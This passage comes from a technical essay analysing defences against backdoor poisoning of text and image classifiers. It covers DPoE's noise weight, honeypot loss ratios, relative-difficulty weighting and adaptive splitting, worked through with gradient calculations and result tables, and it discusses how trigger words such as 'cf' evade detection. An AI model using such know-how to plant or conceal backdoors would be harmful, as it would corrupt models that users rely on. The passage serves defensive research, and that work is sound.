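After training, the defender discards the trigger-only model and classifies new texts with the main model alone, which is essential because combining the two could override the main model's correct predictions. Suppose the main model correctly gives a hostile review containing "cf" a 5% probability of being positive, while the trigger-only model gives it 99%. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and renormalizing would give "positive" a probability of 84%, and the attack would succeed.

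### How much each part shrinks the gradient

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of b, keeping the main model at p = 0.5. Without a defence, the gradient factor would be 0.5 in every row.

| Trigger-only confidence b | Factor with PoE, 1 − p̂ | Weight w | Factor with PoE and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |
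| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |

At b = 0.99, the product alone cuts the factor from 0.5 to 0.01, and the weight cuts it further to 0.0001. The product leaves the factor at 0.5 when b = 0.5 and raises it to 0.9 when b = 0.1, because the main model then has to overcome the trigger-only model's wrong prediction as well as its own uncertainty.

The effect in that last row helps when the example is a clean review that is hard to classify, but does harm when it is a poisoned review whose trigger the trigger-only model has missed. Suppose the trigger is a sentence structure, and the trigger-only model has learned only that "lifeless" is a negative word. It then puts 10% on the false label "positive", and the product pushes the main model towards that label almost twice as hard as ordinary training would. The noise weight can't correct this because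 it stays at 1 whenever b is below the threshold, so the rule removes wrong labels only from poisoned examples that the trigger-only model has caught.

### What the weight adds to the product

From the first row of the table, the weight seems almost unnecessary. In the sentiment dataset, about 13,500 of the 67,349 sentences, or a fifth, are poisoned. If every poisoned sentence had a factor of 0.01 and every clean one a factor of 0.5, the poisoned sentences would supply only about 0.5% of the total push on the main model, even without the weight.

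But as the main model learns what hostile reviews look like, it gives the false label "positive" a lower and lower probability. The table below keeps b at 0.99 and lowers p.

| Main model's probability for the false label, p | No defence, 1 − p | PoE, 1 − p̂ | PoE and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.009 |

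When the main model is as confident that the review is negative as the trigger-only model is that it's positive, the joint probability is 0.5. The poisoned review then pushes the main model as hard as a clean review would push an undecided model under ordinary training. With the product alone, the push toward the false label grows as the main model gets better at classifying reviews. The weight keeps that push below a hundredth of what it would be without the defense in every row.

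The weight matters most once the main model has learned the task. Some evidence suggests that DPoE reaches this point. Liu and colleagues plotted both models' confidence after training on tweets, 20% of which had a syntactic trigger. The trigger-only model had high confidence in the poisoned examples' labels, while the main model had low confidence.

The conflict in the product can also be resolved if the trigger-only model becomes even more confident. At b = 0.9999 and p = 0.01, the joint probability is back to 0.99 and the factor falls to 0.01 without any weight. Whether the trigger-only model becomes that confident depends on how much more it can learn from the poisoned examples, and the weight hinders that learning.

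### The weight also slows the trigger-only model

DPoE multiplies the joint loss, which trains both models, by w. Down-weighting an example therefore reduces what the trigger-only model learns from it by the same proportion as what the main model learns. The weight changes how much the example counts compared with the rest of the batch, but not how its influence is divided between the two models.

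A poisoned example loses more than nine tenths of its influence on the trigger-only model as soon as b passes 0.9. Poisoned examples still below 0.9 keep their full weight, and because they contain the same trigger, learning from them also raises b on the others. But this stops helping once most of the poisoned examples are above the threshold, and they could then stay at a confidence of, say, 0.92 for a long time. With the main model at p = 0.01, the final factor would be 0.072, about 14 times what it would be at b = 0.99.

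One alternative is to weight only the main model's loss. In *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), the weak model trains on every example with its own unweighted loss, so it can keep growing more confident about shortcuts. The drawback for a backdoor defence is that the weak model can also grow more confident about easy clean examples, which then lose weight in the main model's training.

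Ghaddar and colleagues found that this can do real damage. They multiply the weak model's loss by a separate weight, which equals the main model's confidence when that is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The weak model therefore starts with examples that the main model can already handle. When they removed this weight, the share of training examples that the weak model classified correctly with confidence above 0.8 rose from 18% to 23% on MNLI, from 16% to 28% on a fact-checking dataset, and from 30% to 44% on a set of paired questions. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell for all three datasets.

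Their remedy would not transfer well to backdoors. A main model that resists the trigger has low confidence in the poisoned labels, so the remedy would give the trigger-only model a low weight on the examples it is supposed to learn. DPoE's shared weight at least takes effect only once the trigger-only model is confident. It may also limit overconfidence on easy clean examples, since those lose weight in the same way. Separating the benefit from the harm would take an experiment that changes only the trigger-only model's weight.

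### When gradients flow through the weight

Above the threshold, w = 1 − b, so the weight depends on the trigger-only model's output. The programmer can treat the weight as a constant when computing gradients or let the software differentiate through it. If the software differentiates through it, training can adjust the trigger-only model to lower the loss in two ways. It can help the joint prediction match the label, or it can raise b, which shrinks the weight on any remaining error.

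For two classes and β = 1, differentiating the loss with respect to v, the difference between the trigger-only model's logits for the given label and the other one, gives

∂L/∂v = −(1 − b) [(1 − p̂) + b · (−log p̂)]

The first term in the square brackets is the ordinary one, and the second comes from the weight. At b = 0.91, the second term nearly doubles the push on the trigger-only model when p = 0.5 and more than triples it when p = 0.01, where the two models disagree sharply.

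For poisoned examples, the extra push could be useful because it offsets some of the slowdown caused by the weight, but for clean examples above the threshold it is harmful. Suppose the trigger-only model is 91% confident about an easy clean review that the main model still gets wrong. The extra term pushes the trigger-only model to become more confident, which reduces the review's weight further, even though it would be better for the main model to learn from the review. This only affects examples above the threshold. Below it the weight is constant, and the sudden drop at γ contributes nothing to the gradient, so the extra term doesn't push examples across the threshold.

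Holding w constant is the safer choice, and it fits the idea of a weight as a judgement about the example. It isn't clear whether DPoE does this. The formula is consistent with either choice, and the README in Liu and colleagues' code repository covers only installation and how to start a training run.

The question arises for Nam and colleagues because their weight depends on the main model's own loss, but it doesn't arise in the same way for Ghaddar and colleagues, whose weak model's loss does not include the main model's weight.

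### Rules that compare the two models' losses

DPoE's weight depends only on the trigger-only model. Other rules also ask how the main model is doing. Nam and colleagues use what they call relative difficulty:

W = L_weak / (L_weak + L_main)

Both losses are ordinary cross-entropy on the same example. The weight is close to 0 when the weak model fits an example much better than the main model does, close to 1 in the opposite case, and 0.5 when both fit it equally well.

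Nam and colleagues designed the rule for data in which the shortcut predicts the label of almost every example. In one experiment, they coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour indicated the digit in 99.5% of the training examples. Their method raised accuracy from 35% to 63% on test images where colour did not indicate the digit. In that setting, the rule has to find the 0.5% of training examples that go against the shortcut and give them more weight. In a backdoor attack, usually only a small minority of examples follow the shortcut, and the rule has to stop them from influencing training.

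Read literally, their algorithm differentiates the product of the weight W and the main model's loss, including the part of W that depends on that loss. The main model's gradient is then multiplied by W² instead of W, so an example with a weight of 0.1 in effect has a weight of 0.01. Treating W as a constant when computing the gradient avoids this.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, apply the same formula to backdoors in image networks. They train one network on the poisoned data for about five epochs, when its loss is nearly zero on poisoned images but still falling on clean ones, and then freeze it. They then train a second network with the relative-difficulty weight. Because the first network is frozen, its confidence can't collapse or spread to more clean images while the second one learns. But freezing also makes the first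 network's errors permanent, so the choice of when to stop training it is critical. The weight is only part of their defence, which also includes a penalty that pushes the two networks' internal representations to be independent.

Tang and colleagues divide one loss by the other in their honeypot defence:

W = L_H / average L_T

L_H is the honeypot's current loss on the example, and the denominator is the main model's loss averaged over the last t training steps. A low ratio means the honeypot fits the example far better than the main model does. The method then multiplies the main model's loss on the example by σ(W − c), where c is a cut-off and σ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues mention smooth functions such as the sigmoid but use the sign function. That function equals −1 for negative inputs, which would train the main model to get suspicious examples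 wrong. Since they require values between 0 and 1, they presumably mean a step function, which drops an example when W is below c and otherwise keeps it in full.

If the denominator is one average over all recent examples, the rule is equivalent to a threshold on the honeypot's confidence. An example is dropped when that confidence is above exp(−c × average L_T). With c = 0.1, for example, the threshold is 0.93 when the main model's average loss is 0.69, and rises to 0.99 when the loss has fallen to 0.1. The rule therefore drops many examples at first and becomes more lenient as the main model improves, whereas DPoE's γ is fixed. This helps keep clean examples in training, but a poisoned example with a honeypot confidence of 0.97 would also return late in training.

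Tang and colleagues' own explanation suggests a different reading. They describe a feedback loop in which the main model learns clean examples faster, which lowers the denominator for those examples, raises their W and separates them further from the poisoned ones. This loop requires each example, or at least each kind of example, to have its own average. With a single shared average, learning the clean examples would also raise W for the poisoned ones.

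The table compares the weights the rules give in four situations. The honeypot row assumes c = 0.1 and a shared average loss of 0.69.

| Rule | Weak model 0.99, main model 0.50 | Weak 0.99, main 0.01 | Weak 0.99, main 0.99 | Weak 0.70, main 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − b, no threshold | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| DPoE, γ = 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Relative difficulty | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
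| Honeypot ratio with step function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column could represent a fairly easy clean review. The two rules with a threshold leave its weight unchanged, while the other two remove about two thirds of it. This is the best argument for having a threshold despite the jump.

The third column shows the main weakness of relative difficulty. If the main model has also learned the trigger, both losses are tiny, their ratio is uninformative, and the poisoned example regains half its weight. This does little immediate harm, because an example the model already fits hardly changes it. But if the main model later starts to unlearn the trigger, the example will have a substantial weight in pushing it back. DPoE's weight stays at 0.01 whatever the main model does. However, a clean example that both models fit equally well also regains half its weight under relative difficulty, while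 DPoE keeps down-weighting it.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use a different weight, (1 − b)², in their debiased focal loss. This weight is 0.25 at b = 0.5 and 0.0001 at b = 0.99. They present the method as an alternative to the product of experts, and neither was consistently better. On a fact-checking test without the usual shortcuts, ordinary training reached 56.5%, debiased focal loss 64.0% and the product 66.3%. With BERT on hard sentence pairs, debiased focal loss gained 2.5 points and the product 1.6. DPoE combines a weight with the product. Above the threshold, when the main model is undecided, its combined gradient factor is (1 − b)², twice that of debiased focal loss in the same situation.

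### Why not just remove the suspects?

The simplest rule gives suspicious examples a weight of zero. Many defences do this by discarding them before the final training run, as He and colleagues do with texts that contain extreme outlier words. This would be right if the defender knew for certain which examples were poisoned, since a model learns nothing useful from a wrong label.

Small weights add up when many examples push the model in the same direction, as examples with the same trigger do. Together, the 13,500 poisoned sentences in the sentiment data would have the weight of 135 ordinary ones at b = 0.99, and of 1,080 at b = 0.92. That could be enough to plant a backdoor without the product of experts to absorb the trigger, since Li and colleagues found that most attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded with 250 poisoned images out of 50,000. Soft weighting is therefore riskier as a defence on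 its own than as an addition to the product.

Soft weighting also has little advantage over removal for a clean example that gets a very low weight, since an example with a weight of 0.05 has almost as little influence on training as one with a weight of zero. DPoE does recompute the weight every time the example comes up, so the example can regain influence if the trigger-only model becomes less confident about it. The honeypot rule allows the same recovery without soft weights, because it decides each time whether to keep or drop the whole example. Examples removed before training can't recover this way, but removal does give the defender a list of suspects to inspect and a dataset on which to train any model by ordinary means.

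The rule weights each example by 1 − b, where b is the probability the trigger-only model assigns to the example's label. Soft weights would be well justified if 1 − b were instead the probability that the example is clean, because each example would then count in proportion to how trustworthy its label is. Suppose half of all examples at b = 0.99 are poisoned and the other half are clean reviews containing "wonderful". Weighting by the probability that the label is correct would give each example about 0.5. The rule gives each one 0.01, and would do the same if none were poisoned.

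## Which clean examples lose weight, and what that costs

The weighting rule uses high confidence as a sign of poison, but the trigger-only model can also be confident about a clean review, either because the review contains a word that nearly always goes with its label or because the model has memorised it. How much the rule harms the main model depends on which clean examples lose weight and how much the main model would have learned from them.

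### Five reviews

This table uses hypothetical confidence values, with γ = 0.9, β = 1 and a main model that still gives each label equal probability. Under ordinary training, every review would therefore update that model with a factor of 0.5.

| Review | Label | Trigger-only confidence b | Weight | Push with PoE and weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned: a hostile review with "cf" added | Positive (false) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
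| Easy: "A wonderful film" | Positive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Hard: "Wonderful, if you enjoy watching paint dry" | Negative | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Labelling mistake: "A wonderful film" | Negative (false) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Rare group: praise for a kabuki film | Positive | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

The easy review loses almost as much influence as the poisoned one, although its label is correct. Easy examples are common in ordinary datasets. In *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), a model that used only the overlap between two questions' words was very confident about a large portion of the question pairs in one set. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) found in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* that 62% of the sentence pairs in MNLI and 67% of the examples in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, were classified correctly by both BERT and TinyBERT, a much smaller relative that served as the weak model.

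A threshold of 0.9 flags fewer examples than that, because a prediction can be correct without being confident. Ghaddar and colleagues' weak model was both correct and more than 80% confident on 18% of MNLI, which is still a lot of clean data to treat as suspect.

In their argument for the product of experts, Liu and colleagues assume that the trigger-only model spreads its probability evenly over the classes when a text contains no trigger. If that were true, b would be about 0.5 on every clean review and the threshold would never affect one. Elsewhere in the paper they make the weaker claim that confidence is much higher on poisoned examples than on most clean ones. The rule's harm comes from down-weighting the remaining clean examples.

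A model that has learned only what "wonderful" usually means can't distinguish the third and fourth reviews, because both contain the word and both are labelled "negative". The noise weight doesn't change their influence on the main model, and the product of experts nearly doubles it. The increase is useful for the ironic review, which can teach the main model something that the word alone can't, but harmful for the mislabelled one. The rule therefore protects the main model from the attacker's wrong labels but not from an annotator's, unless the annotator's mistake agrees with a simple cue, as when someone labels the ironic review "positive".

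The fifth review belongs to a small group with a distinctive word. Suppose "kabuki" occurs in 40 reviews and all of them are positive. Its z-score, the measure He and colleagues use to find suspicious words, is about 6, compared with 32 for a "cf" that occurs in 1,000 positive reviews. The evidence is weaker but of the same kind, since both are rare words that perfectly predict one label. If the trigger-only model trains on these reviews often enough to learn the word, the rule will treat them as poison.

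### Most suspects can be clean even when the detector is good

Poisoned examples are usually a small minority, so even a low false-alarm rate can flag more clean examples than poisoned ones. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 examples, 500 are poisoned, and the trigger-only model is highly confident about 95% of the poisoned examples and 10% of the clean ones. The rule then flags 475 poisoned examples and 950 of the 9,500 clean ones, so two thirds of the flagged examples are clean.

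The next table keeps the same two detection rates and changes only the poison rate.

| Poison rate | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Clean share of flagged examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 | 800 | 30% |
| 5% | 475 | 950 | 67% |
| 1% | 95 | 990 | 91% |
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |

For 90% of its suspects to be poisoned at a poison rate of 5%, the rule could flag only about 0.6% of the clean examples. Detectors can do much worse. When Tang and colleagues tried Anti-Backdoor Learning on text, at most 15.6% of the suspects were poisoned, although that method uses a full-size model.

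The defence can be worthwhile even if most of the examples it flags are clean. In the 5% example, the rule suppresses 95% of the wrong labels and a tenth of the clean data. Losing a random tenth would hardly matter on a large dataset, but the flagged tenth contains the reviews with the plainest wording and perhaps whole groups like the kabuki reviews.

Some of this down-weighting serves no purpose. If the attacker's target label is "positive", no poisoned review is labelled "negative", yet the rule also reduces the weight of clean reviews that call a film "terrible" and are labelled "negative". A defender who knew the target label could keep those reviews at full weight. Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest, for a different reason, that weights should depend on the class as well as on the weak model's loss.

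### When hard clean examples lose weight

Hard clean examples mostly keep their weight under DPoE's rule because the trigger-only model gets them wrong or is unsure about them. A defence of this type can still down-weight them in three ways.

A hard clean example can lose weight because it contains an easy cue. A negative review might call a film "a wonderful cure for insomnia". If "insomnia" appears in only a few reviews, all of them negative, the trigger-only model can learn to predict the label confidently from that word alone. The example then loses weight even though the main model could still learn from the joke. The same happens if the trigger-only model trains long enough to memorise individual reviews.

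Rules that also use the main model's loss create a second risk. Suppose the honeypot's loss on a clean review is 0.3 and the main model's loss is 3, which correspond to confidences of 74% and 5%. Tang and colleagues' ratio is then

W = L_H / L_T = 0.3 / 3 = 0.1

which is exactly at their cut-off of 0.1. The relative-difficulty formula of Nam and colleagues gives the review a weight of 0.09. DPoE would give it full weight, since 74% is below the threshold. The ratio is low here mainly because the main model finds the review hard, which is no evidence that anyone tampered with it.

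This applies only if the ratio's denominator is a separate average for each example or each kind of example. With a shared average loss of 0.69, the same review would have a ratio of 0.43 and stay in training.

Using the main model's loss protects easy clean examples. Once the main model has learned what "wonderful" means, its loss on "A wonderful film" is small, so the ratio is high and the review regains weight in training. Compared with DPoE's rule, a ratio therefore shifts some of the down-weighting from easy clean examples to hard ones.

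Graf and colleagues use two thresholds to select suspected poison for tuning the defence. They require high confidence from the weak models and low confidence from the main model. Raising the weak-model threshold helps exclude hard clean examples, and lowering the main-model threshold helps exclude easy ones. A weighting rule with both conditions would spare the easy review, the ironic one and the labelling mistake in the first table, but it would still suppress a hard review that happens to contain a giveaway word.

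Tang and colleagues tracked their ratio during training on SST-2 with a word trigger. After about 500 steps it was clearly lower on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and the clean average continued to rise. These are batch averages, so a minority of hard clean examples could still have a ratio that stays low.

The third risk is permanent removal, which does the most harm when the model has few other examples from which to learn the same thing. Dropping examples only temporarily, as the honeypot does, seems to do less harm. When Tang and colleagues replaced their all-or-nothing weights with smooth ones, clean accuracy did not improve.

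### Low loss can also mean that a label is right

Research on ordinary label noise treats low loss as a sign that an example is trustworthy rather than suspect. Careless mistakes have little in common, so a network has to memorise each one separately, which happens late in training. In a dataset with both careless mistakes and poison, a weak model will tend to have a higher loss on the mistakes than on the poison.

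Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, treat low loss as a sign of a clean label even though they are defending against backdoors. They start with a "clean pool" of ten trusted images per class and put everything else in a "polluted pool". They train the model on the clean pool with its labels and on the polluted pool without them. They then move the images with the lowest loss into the clean pool, and repeat the split as training continues. Poisoned images keep a high loss because the model has not learned to associate the trigger with the target label. Turner and colleagues' classifier, trained on 1,024 clean images, found poisoned images for the same reason.

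DPoE treats high confidence as a sign of poisoning, so it confuses easy clean examples with poisoned ones. Adaptive splitting looks for high loss instead, which makes hard clean examples the ones it mixes up with the poison. Gao and colleagues found that after the first two stages of training, most clean images had a loss near zero, but some had losses as high as the poisoned images'.

To separate these, they added a test of how quickly each example can be learned:

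1. Copy the current model.
2. Train the copy for one epoch on the entire dataset, including the suspect labels. Gao and colleagues update only its last three layers.
3. Measure how much the loss on each image has fallen.
4. Move the images with the smallest fall into the clean pool, and discard the copy.

The loss falls much faster on poisoned images than on hard clean ones, because the copy needs to learn only one trigger for all the poisoned images but something different for each hard clean image. Gao and colleagues counted the 5,000 images with the highest loss as hard. Their clean pool came to include far more of these than the pool from DBD, an earlier splitting defence, and similarly few poisoned images.

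A DPoE defender can't use this remedy directly, because they have no trusted examples. It also doesn't help a clean group with a distinctive feature, which the copy might learn as quickly as a trigger. But it does show that a model can learn hard and poisoned examples at different speeds even when their losses are equal.

### Are easy examples worth keeping?

Liu and colleagues defend the loss of easy examples by citing Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. The paper argues that in language understanding, every correlation between a single simple feature and a label is spurious. Someone who knows English knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues define a "competency problem" as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label. With two classes,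 this means

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ

Real datasets don't meet this condition. To model why, Gardner and colleagues imagine a person who collects examples from an ideal, balanced source but discards some that don't fit their expectations. If this person rejects a negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and draws again, the share of positive examples among those with the word becomes 1/(2 − r). At r = 0.9 this is 91%. Collecting more data the same way leaves the share at 91% and only makes it statistically more certain.

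The noise weight nearly satisfies this definition. Suppose 1,000 reviews contain "wonderful", of which 950 are positive and 50 negative, so the weak model assigns 95% probability to "positive". The positive reviews get a weight of 0.05 each, or 47.5 in total. The negative ones keep their full weight, for a total of 50, so after weighting, "wonderful" barely helps predict the label.

The product of experts has a similar effect on its own. If the weak model accounts for the 95%, the main model fits the data best by treating the word as neutral. Combining the product of experts with down-weighting corrects for the same word twice. With the weak model fixed at 95%, the weighted loss is lowest when the joint probability of "positive" is 49%. To reach that, the main model has to give "positive" a probability of about 5%, so it would learn that "wonderful" is a sign of a bad film.

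That is an extreme case, since real reviews contain other evidence and DPoE's trigger-only model isn't fixed. As the weighted loss lowers the joint prediction, the trigger-only model's confidence also falls, and once it drops below the threshold, the positive reviews regain their full weight. Still, a reason to ignore a word doesn't justify training a model to learn the opposite of its meaning.

Gardner and colleagues also concede that using a word like "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately, and harmful only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Most people who defend a classifier against poisoning want accurate classification.

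Even someone who wants the second has reason to keep easy examples, because a main model may learn something from them that a weak model doesn't. Amirkhani and Pilehvar tested this by deleting one word or part of a word at a time and measuring how much each model's score for the correct label changed. They then compared the two models' patterns, using two people's judgments of 1,000 examples to decide when patterns counted as different.

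On about a third of the easy examples in MNLI, the weak model and BERT relied on clearly different parts of the text. With TinyBERT on the fact-checking data, the share was close to half. In one example, the weak model predicted "contradiction" mostly because of the word "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the first sentence and "never worked" in the second. Amirkhani and Pilehvar call down-weighting such examples an unnecessary waste of training data. They add that even when the main model uses different words from the weak model, it may still rely on a shortcut of its own.

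Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, raise the deeper problem that a trigger and a natural feature may not differ at all. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet cat images and left the labels unchanged. After training on these images, the model was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat was added to other images. Every training image was at least somewhat realistic and every label was correct. Even without tampering with the training data, adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and antlers have a similar effect for the class "deer" on CIFAR-10.

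Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors is impossible without an assumption about the data or the attack. Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature φ as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is how well the model does, on average, on examples with the feature after training on exactly k others that have it. A feature is strong if one more example makes a large difference. The trigger-only model relies on a related assumption, that the trigger is the easiest feature to learn.

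Rare groups do badly under either assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues' example of a strong natural feature is a rare dog breed, for which one more training image helps a lot, whereas another image of sky or grass adds little. The kabuki reviews are in the same position as the rare breed.

Treating these clean examples as suspect is partly justified. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, it would also make a more effective backdoor, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to flag one and not the other. An attacker who discovered that "kabuki" makes any review positive could exploit this without poisoning any data. But people who write about kabuki films still need a classifier that works for them, and Khaddaj and colleagues also note that many features important for generalisation appear in only a few examples.

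I̶n practice the value of an easy example probably depends on how many others resemble it.

If thousands of reviews say "wonderful", the main model can lose most of them and still learn the word from those just below the threshold. A group of 40 reviews is too small for this. The rule will therefore probably have little effect on overall accuracy and a larger effect on small groups.

### Accuracy when there is no poison

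Training on clean data shows most directly how much down-weighting clean examples hurts accuracy, because every example that loses weight is a false alarm. Liu and colleagues ran this test on their three text datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training on unpoisoned text | SST-2 | Offensive tweets | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.16 | 83.47 | 94.49 |
| PoE alone | 91.27 | 83.29 | 94.32 |
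| DPoE with the noise weight | 91.54 | 83.93 | 94.21 |
| DPoE with R-Drop | 91.76 | 85.10 | 94.37 |
| DPoE with symmetric cross-entropy | 91.43 | 84.98 | 94.89 |

With the noise weight, accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on two datasets and slightly lower on the third. On test sets of the standard size, the differences amount to about seven film-review sentences, four tweets and 21 news items. They are too small to show a benefit, but they rule out a large loss of overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the effect on small groups can't be determined from these results.

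The tweet results are also relevant to labelling mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest that their denoising step can beat ordinary training because it reduces the effect of wrong labels already in the data. This explanation fits R-Drop and symmetric cross-entropy, which are general remedies for noisy labels and gained about 1.5 points. It fits the noise weight less well, since that rule leaves most ordinary mistakes at full weight and gained only 0.5 points.

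Image defences can lose much more. Zhu and colleagues trained networks with a range of defences on clean data from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which has 43 classes of German traffic signs.

| Defence on unpoisoned images | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.19 | 99.33 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 70.35 | 83.90 |
| DBD | 70.10 | 91.16 |
| Gao and colleagues' adaptive splitting | 85.96 | 96.12 |
| Zhang and colleagues' relative-difficulty weight | 84.51 | 75.45 |
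| Zhu and colleagues' parallel branch | 90.37 | 98.90 |

Zhu and colleagues explain that defences which divide the data always treat part of it as poisoned, even when none is. Anti-Backdoor Learning also makes the model unlearn the examples it has isolated. On CIFAR-10, the model was less accurate when trained on clean data than when trained on data with a BadNets patch, presumably because the patched data contained examples that should be unlearned.

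Zhang and colleagues' defence is the closest in this table to DPoE's rule, since it also multiplies each example's loss by a weight based on a second model. It lost 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 23.9 on the traffic signs. Its frozen weak model may already have learned many easy clean images, whose weights would then stay low. But other parts of the method could have caused these drops, and Zhu and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method.

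The contrast with the text results may come from pretraining. A pretrained language model can already tell praise from criticism fairly well, so it needs few easy reviews to adapt to the task. A network that starts from random weights has to learn what a car looks like from the training set, and easy pictures of cars help it begin. If this is right, DPoE's good results on clean text are weak evidence of how much the same rule would hurt performance when training from scratch.

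### Ways of giving the weight back

One remedy is to gradually flatten the weak model's probabilities, which Utama and colleagues call annealing. They needed it because their weak model picked up several kinds of shortcut at once, which reduced the weight of many examples. This in effect shrank the training set, which lowers accuracy on ordinary test data. They acknowledge that annealing may let the main model learn the shortcuts after all, but they got good results when the flattening remained slight.

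Annealing would have a different effect if combined with DPoE's threshold. Suppose there are two classes, γ is 0.9, and the exponent that flattens the probabilities falls from 1 to 0.5. Only examples with an original confidence above 0.988 remain above the threshold. An easy review at 0.95 abruptly returns to full weight, while a poisoned one at 0.99 still has a weight of only 0.09. This is similar to raising the threshold during training. It helps if the trigger-only model is more confident about poison than about any clean example, but a poisoned review at 0.95 would also return to full weight.

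Zhu and colleagues' remedy gives easy examples back to the main model throughout training. During training, their network's prediction is a weighted average of its two branches' predictions:

P = w_o · P_o + w_h · P_h

Here P_o is the main branch's prediction and P_h the shallow branch's. The weights depend on entropy, which measures how undecided a prediction is:

E(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k

w_o = E(P_o) / (E(P_o) + E(P_h)), and w_h = 1 − w_o

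The less certain branch gets the larger weight. For example, if the shallow branch assigns 99% probability to one of two classes and the main branch assigns 60%, their entropies are 0.06 and 0.67, so the main branch gets 92% of the weight. When the weak model is confident, DPoE reduces how much the main model learns from the example, whereas this rule gives the main branch most of the weight in the prediction.

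On its own, the rule would also assign the poisoned images to the main branch. Zhu and colleagues prevent this with additional losses that push the two branches towards different predictions and keep the shallow one close to what it first learned. For a poisoned image, the shallow branch continues to predict the target label, and the main branch moves to some other class. In one case, the main branch became almost certain of a wrong class other than the target. Its entropy fell below the shallow branch's, so the shallow branch got nearly all the weight and the main branch received little training signal towards the attacker's label.

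The opposite happens with easy clean images. The shallow branch comes to predict the target class for nearly everything with high confidence. The main branch remains less certain, so it keeps the larger weight and can go on learning the correct labels.

Zhu and colleagues compared this scheme with fixed weights and with a version that swaps the two entropy weights. All results are for CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch.

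| Weights for main and shallow branch | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 82.22% | 0.00% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 82.04% | 0.00% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 85.09% | 47.70% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 88.71% | 92.28% |
| Entropy weights, swapped | 88.78% | 0.00% |
| Entropy weights | 89.83% | 0.00% |

In every fixed setting where the main branch's share was small enough to avoid the backdoor, that branch also missed clean knowledge that the shallow branch had captured. The entropy weights avoided this trade-off, and the swapped version, which favours the more certain branch, mostly avoided it too. The entropy weights gained 7.6 points over equal weights, and the swapped version gained 6.6. Letting the weights vary between examples seems to matter more than giving the easy ones back to the main branch, at least for this simple trigger.

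Zhu and colleagues compared a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images with one trained on poisoned data under their defence. Accuracy on the target class fell from 90.8% to 84.4%, which accounts for about 60% of the overall decline. No other class lost more than 2.8 points. This makes sense because the target class's clean images carry the same label as the poison, and the shallow branch predicts that label for almost everything.

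Rare classes did better than the kabuki example might suggest. On nine traffic signs that each made up less than 0.8% of the training data, accuracy averaged 88.5% with the defence and 89.0% for the clean network, rising on some signs and falling on others. Zhu and colleagues explain that the shallow branch has too little capacity to learn these signs, so the main branch learns them instead. Rarity can therefore protect a group when its examples are as complicated as any others, but a group is at risk if a weak model can recognise it from a single simple feature.

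## Setting the threshold without clean data

A defender who wants to protect groups like the kabuki reviews can raise the threshold, so an example loses weight only when the trigger-only model is almost certain of its label. But if the threshold is too high, poisoned examples keep their weight too. The honeypot defence provides the clearest measurements of this trade-off. Raising its cut-off, c, drops more examples, which is the opposite of the effect of raising DPoE's γ.

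### What a wrong threshold costs

Tang and colleagues tried five values of c on two sets of film reviews with 5% poison. The results at c = 0.1 match those they report for a word trigger. The second column of the table gives, for each c, the honeypot confidence above which the rule drops an example, assuming that the main model has a single average loss of 0.69. The other columns are in percent.

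| c | Drops examples above | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 attack success | IMDB accuracy | IMDB attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 93.57 | 34.57 | 93.37 | 46.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 93.71 | 6.52 | 93.72 | 5.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 93.32 | 6.34 | 93.01 | 6.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 83.54 | 13.42 | 87.34 | 18.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 67.10 | 30.28 | 63.11 | 34.75 |

The attack success rate is high at c = 0.05, probably because some poisoned examples stay in training, as Tang and colleagues suggest. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because on SST-2 it is only 0.14 points lower than at c = 0.1, and repeated runs at c = 0.1 varied by about 0.7 points.

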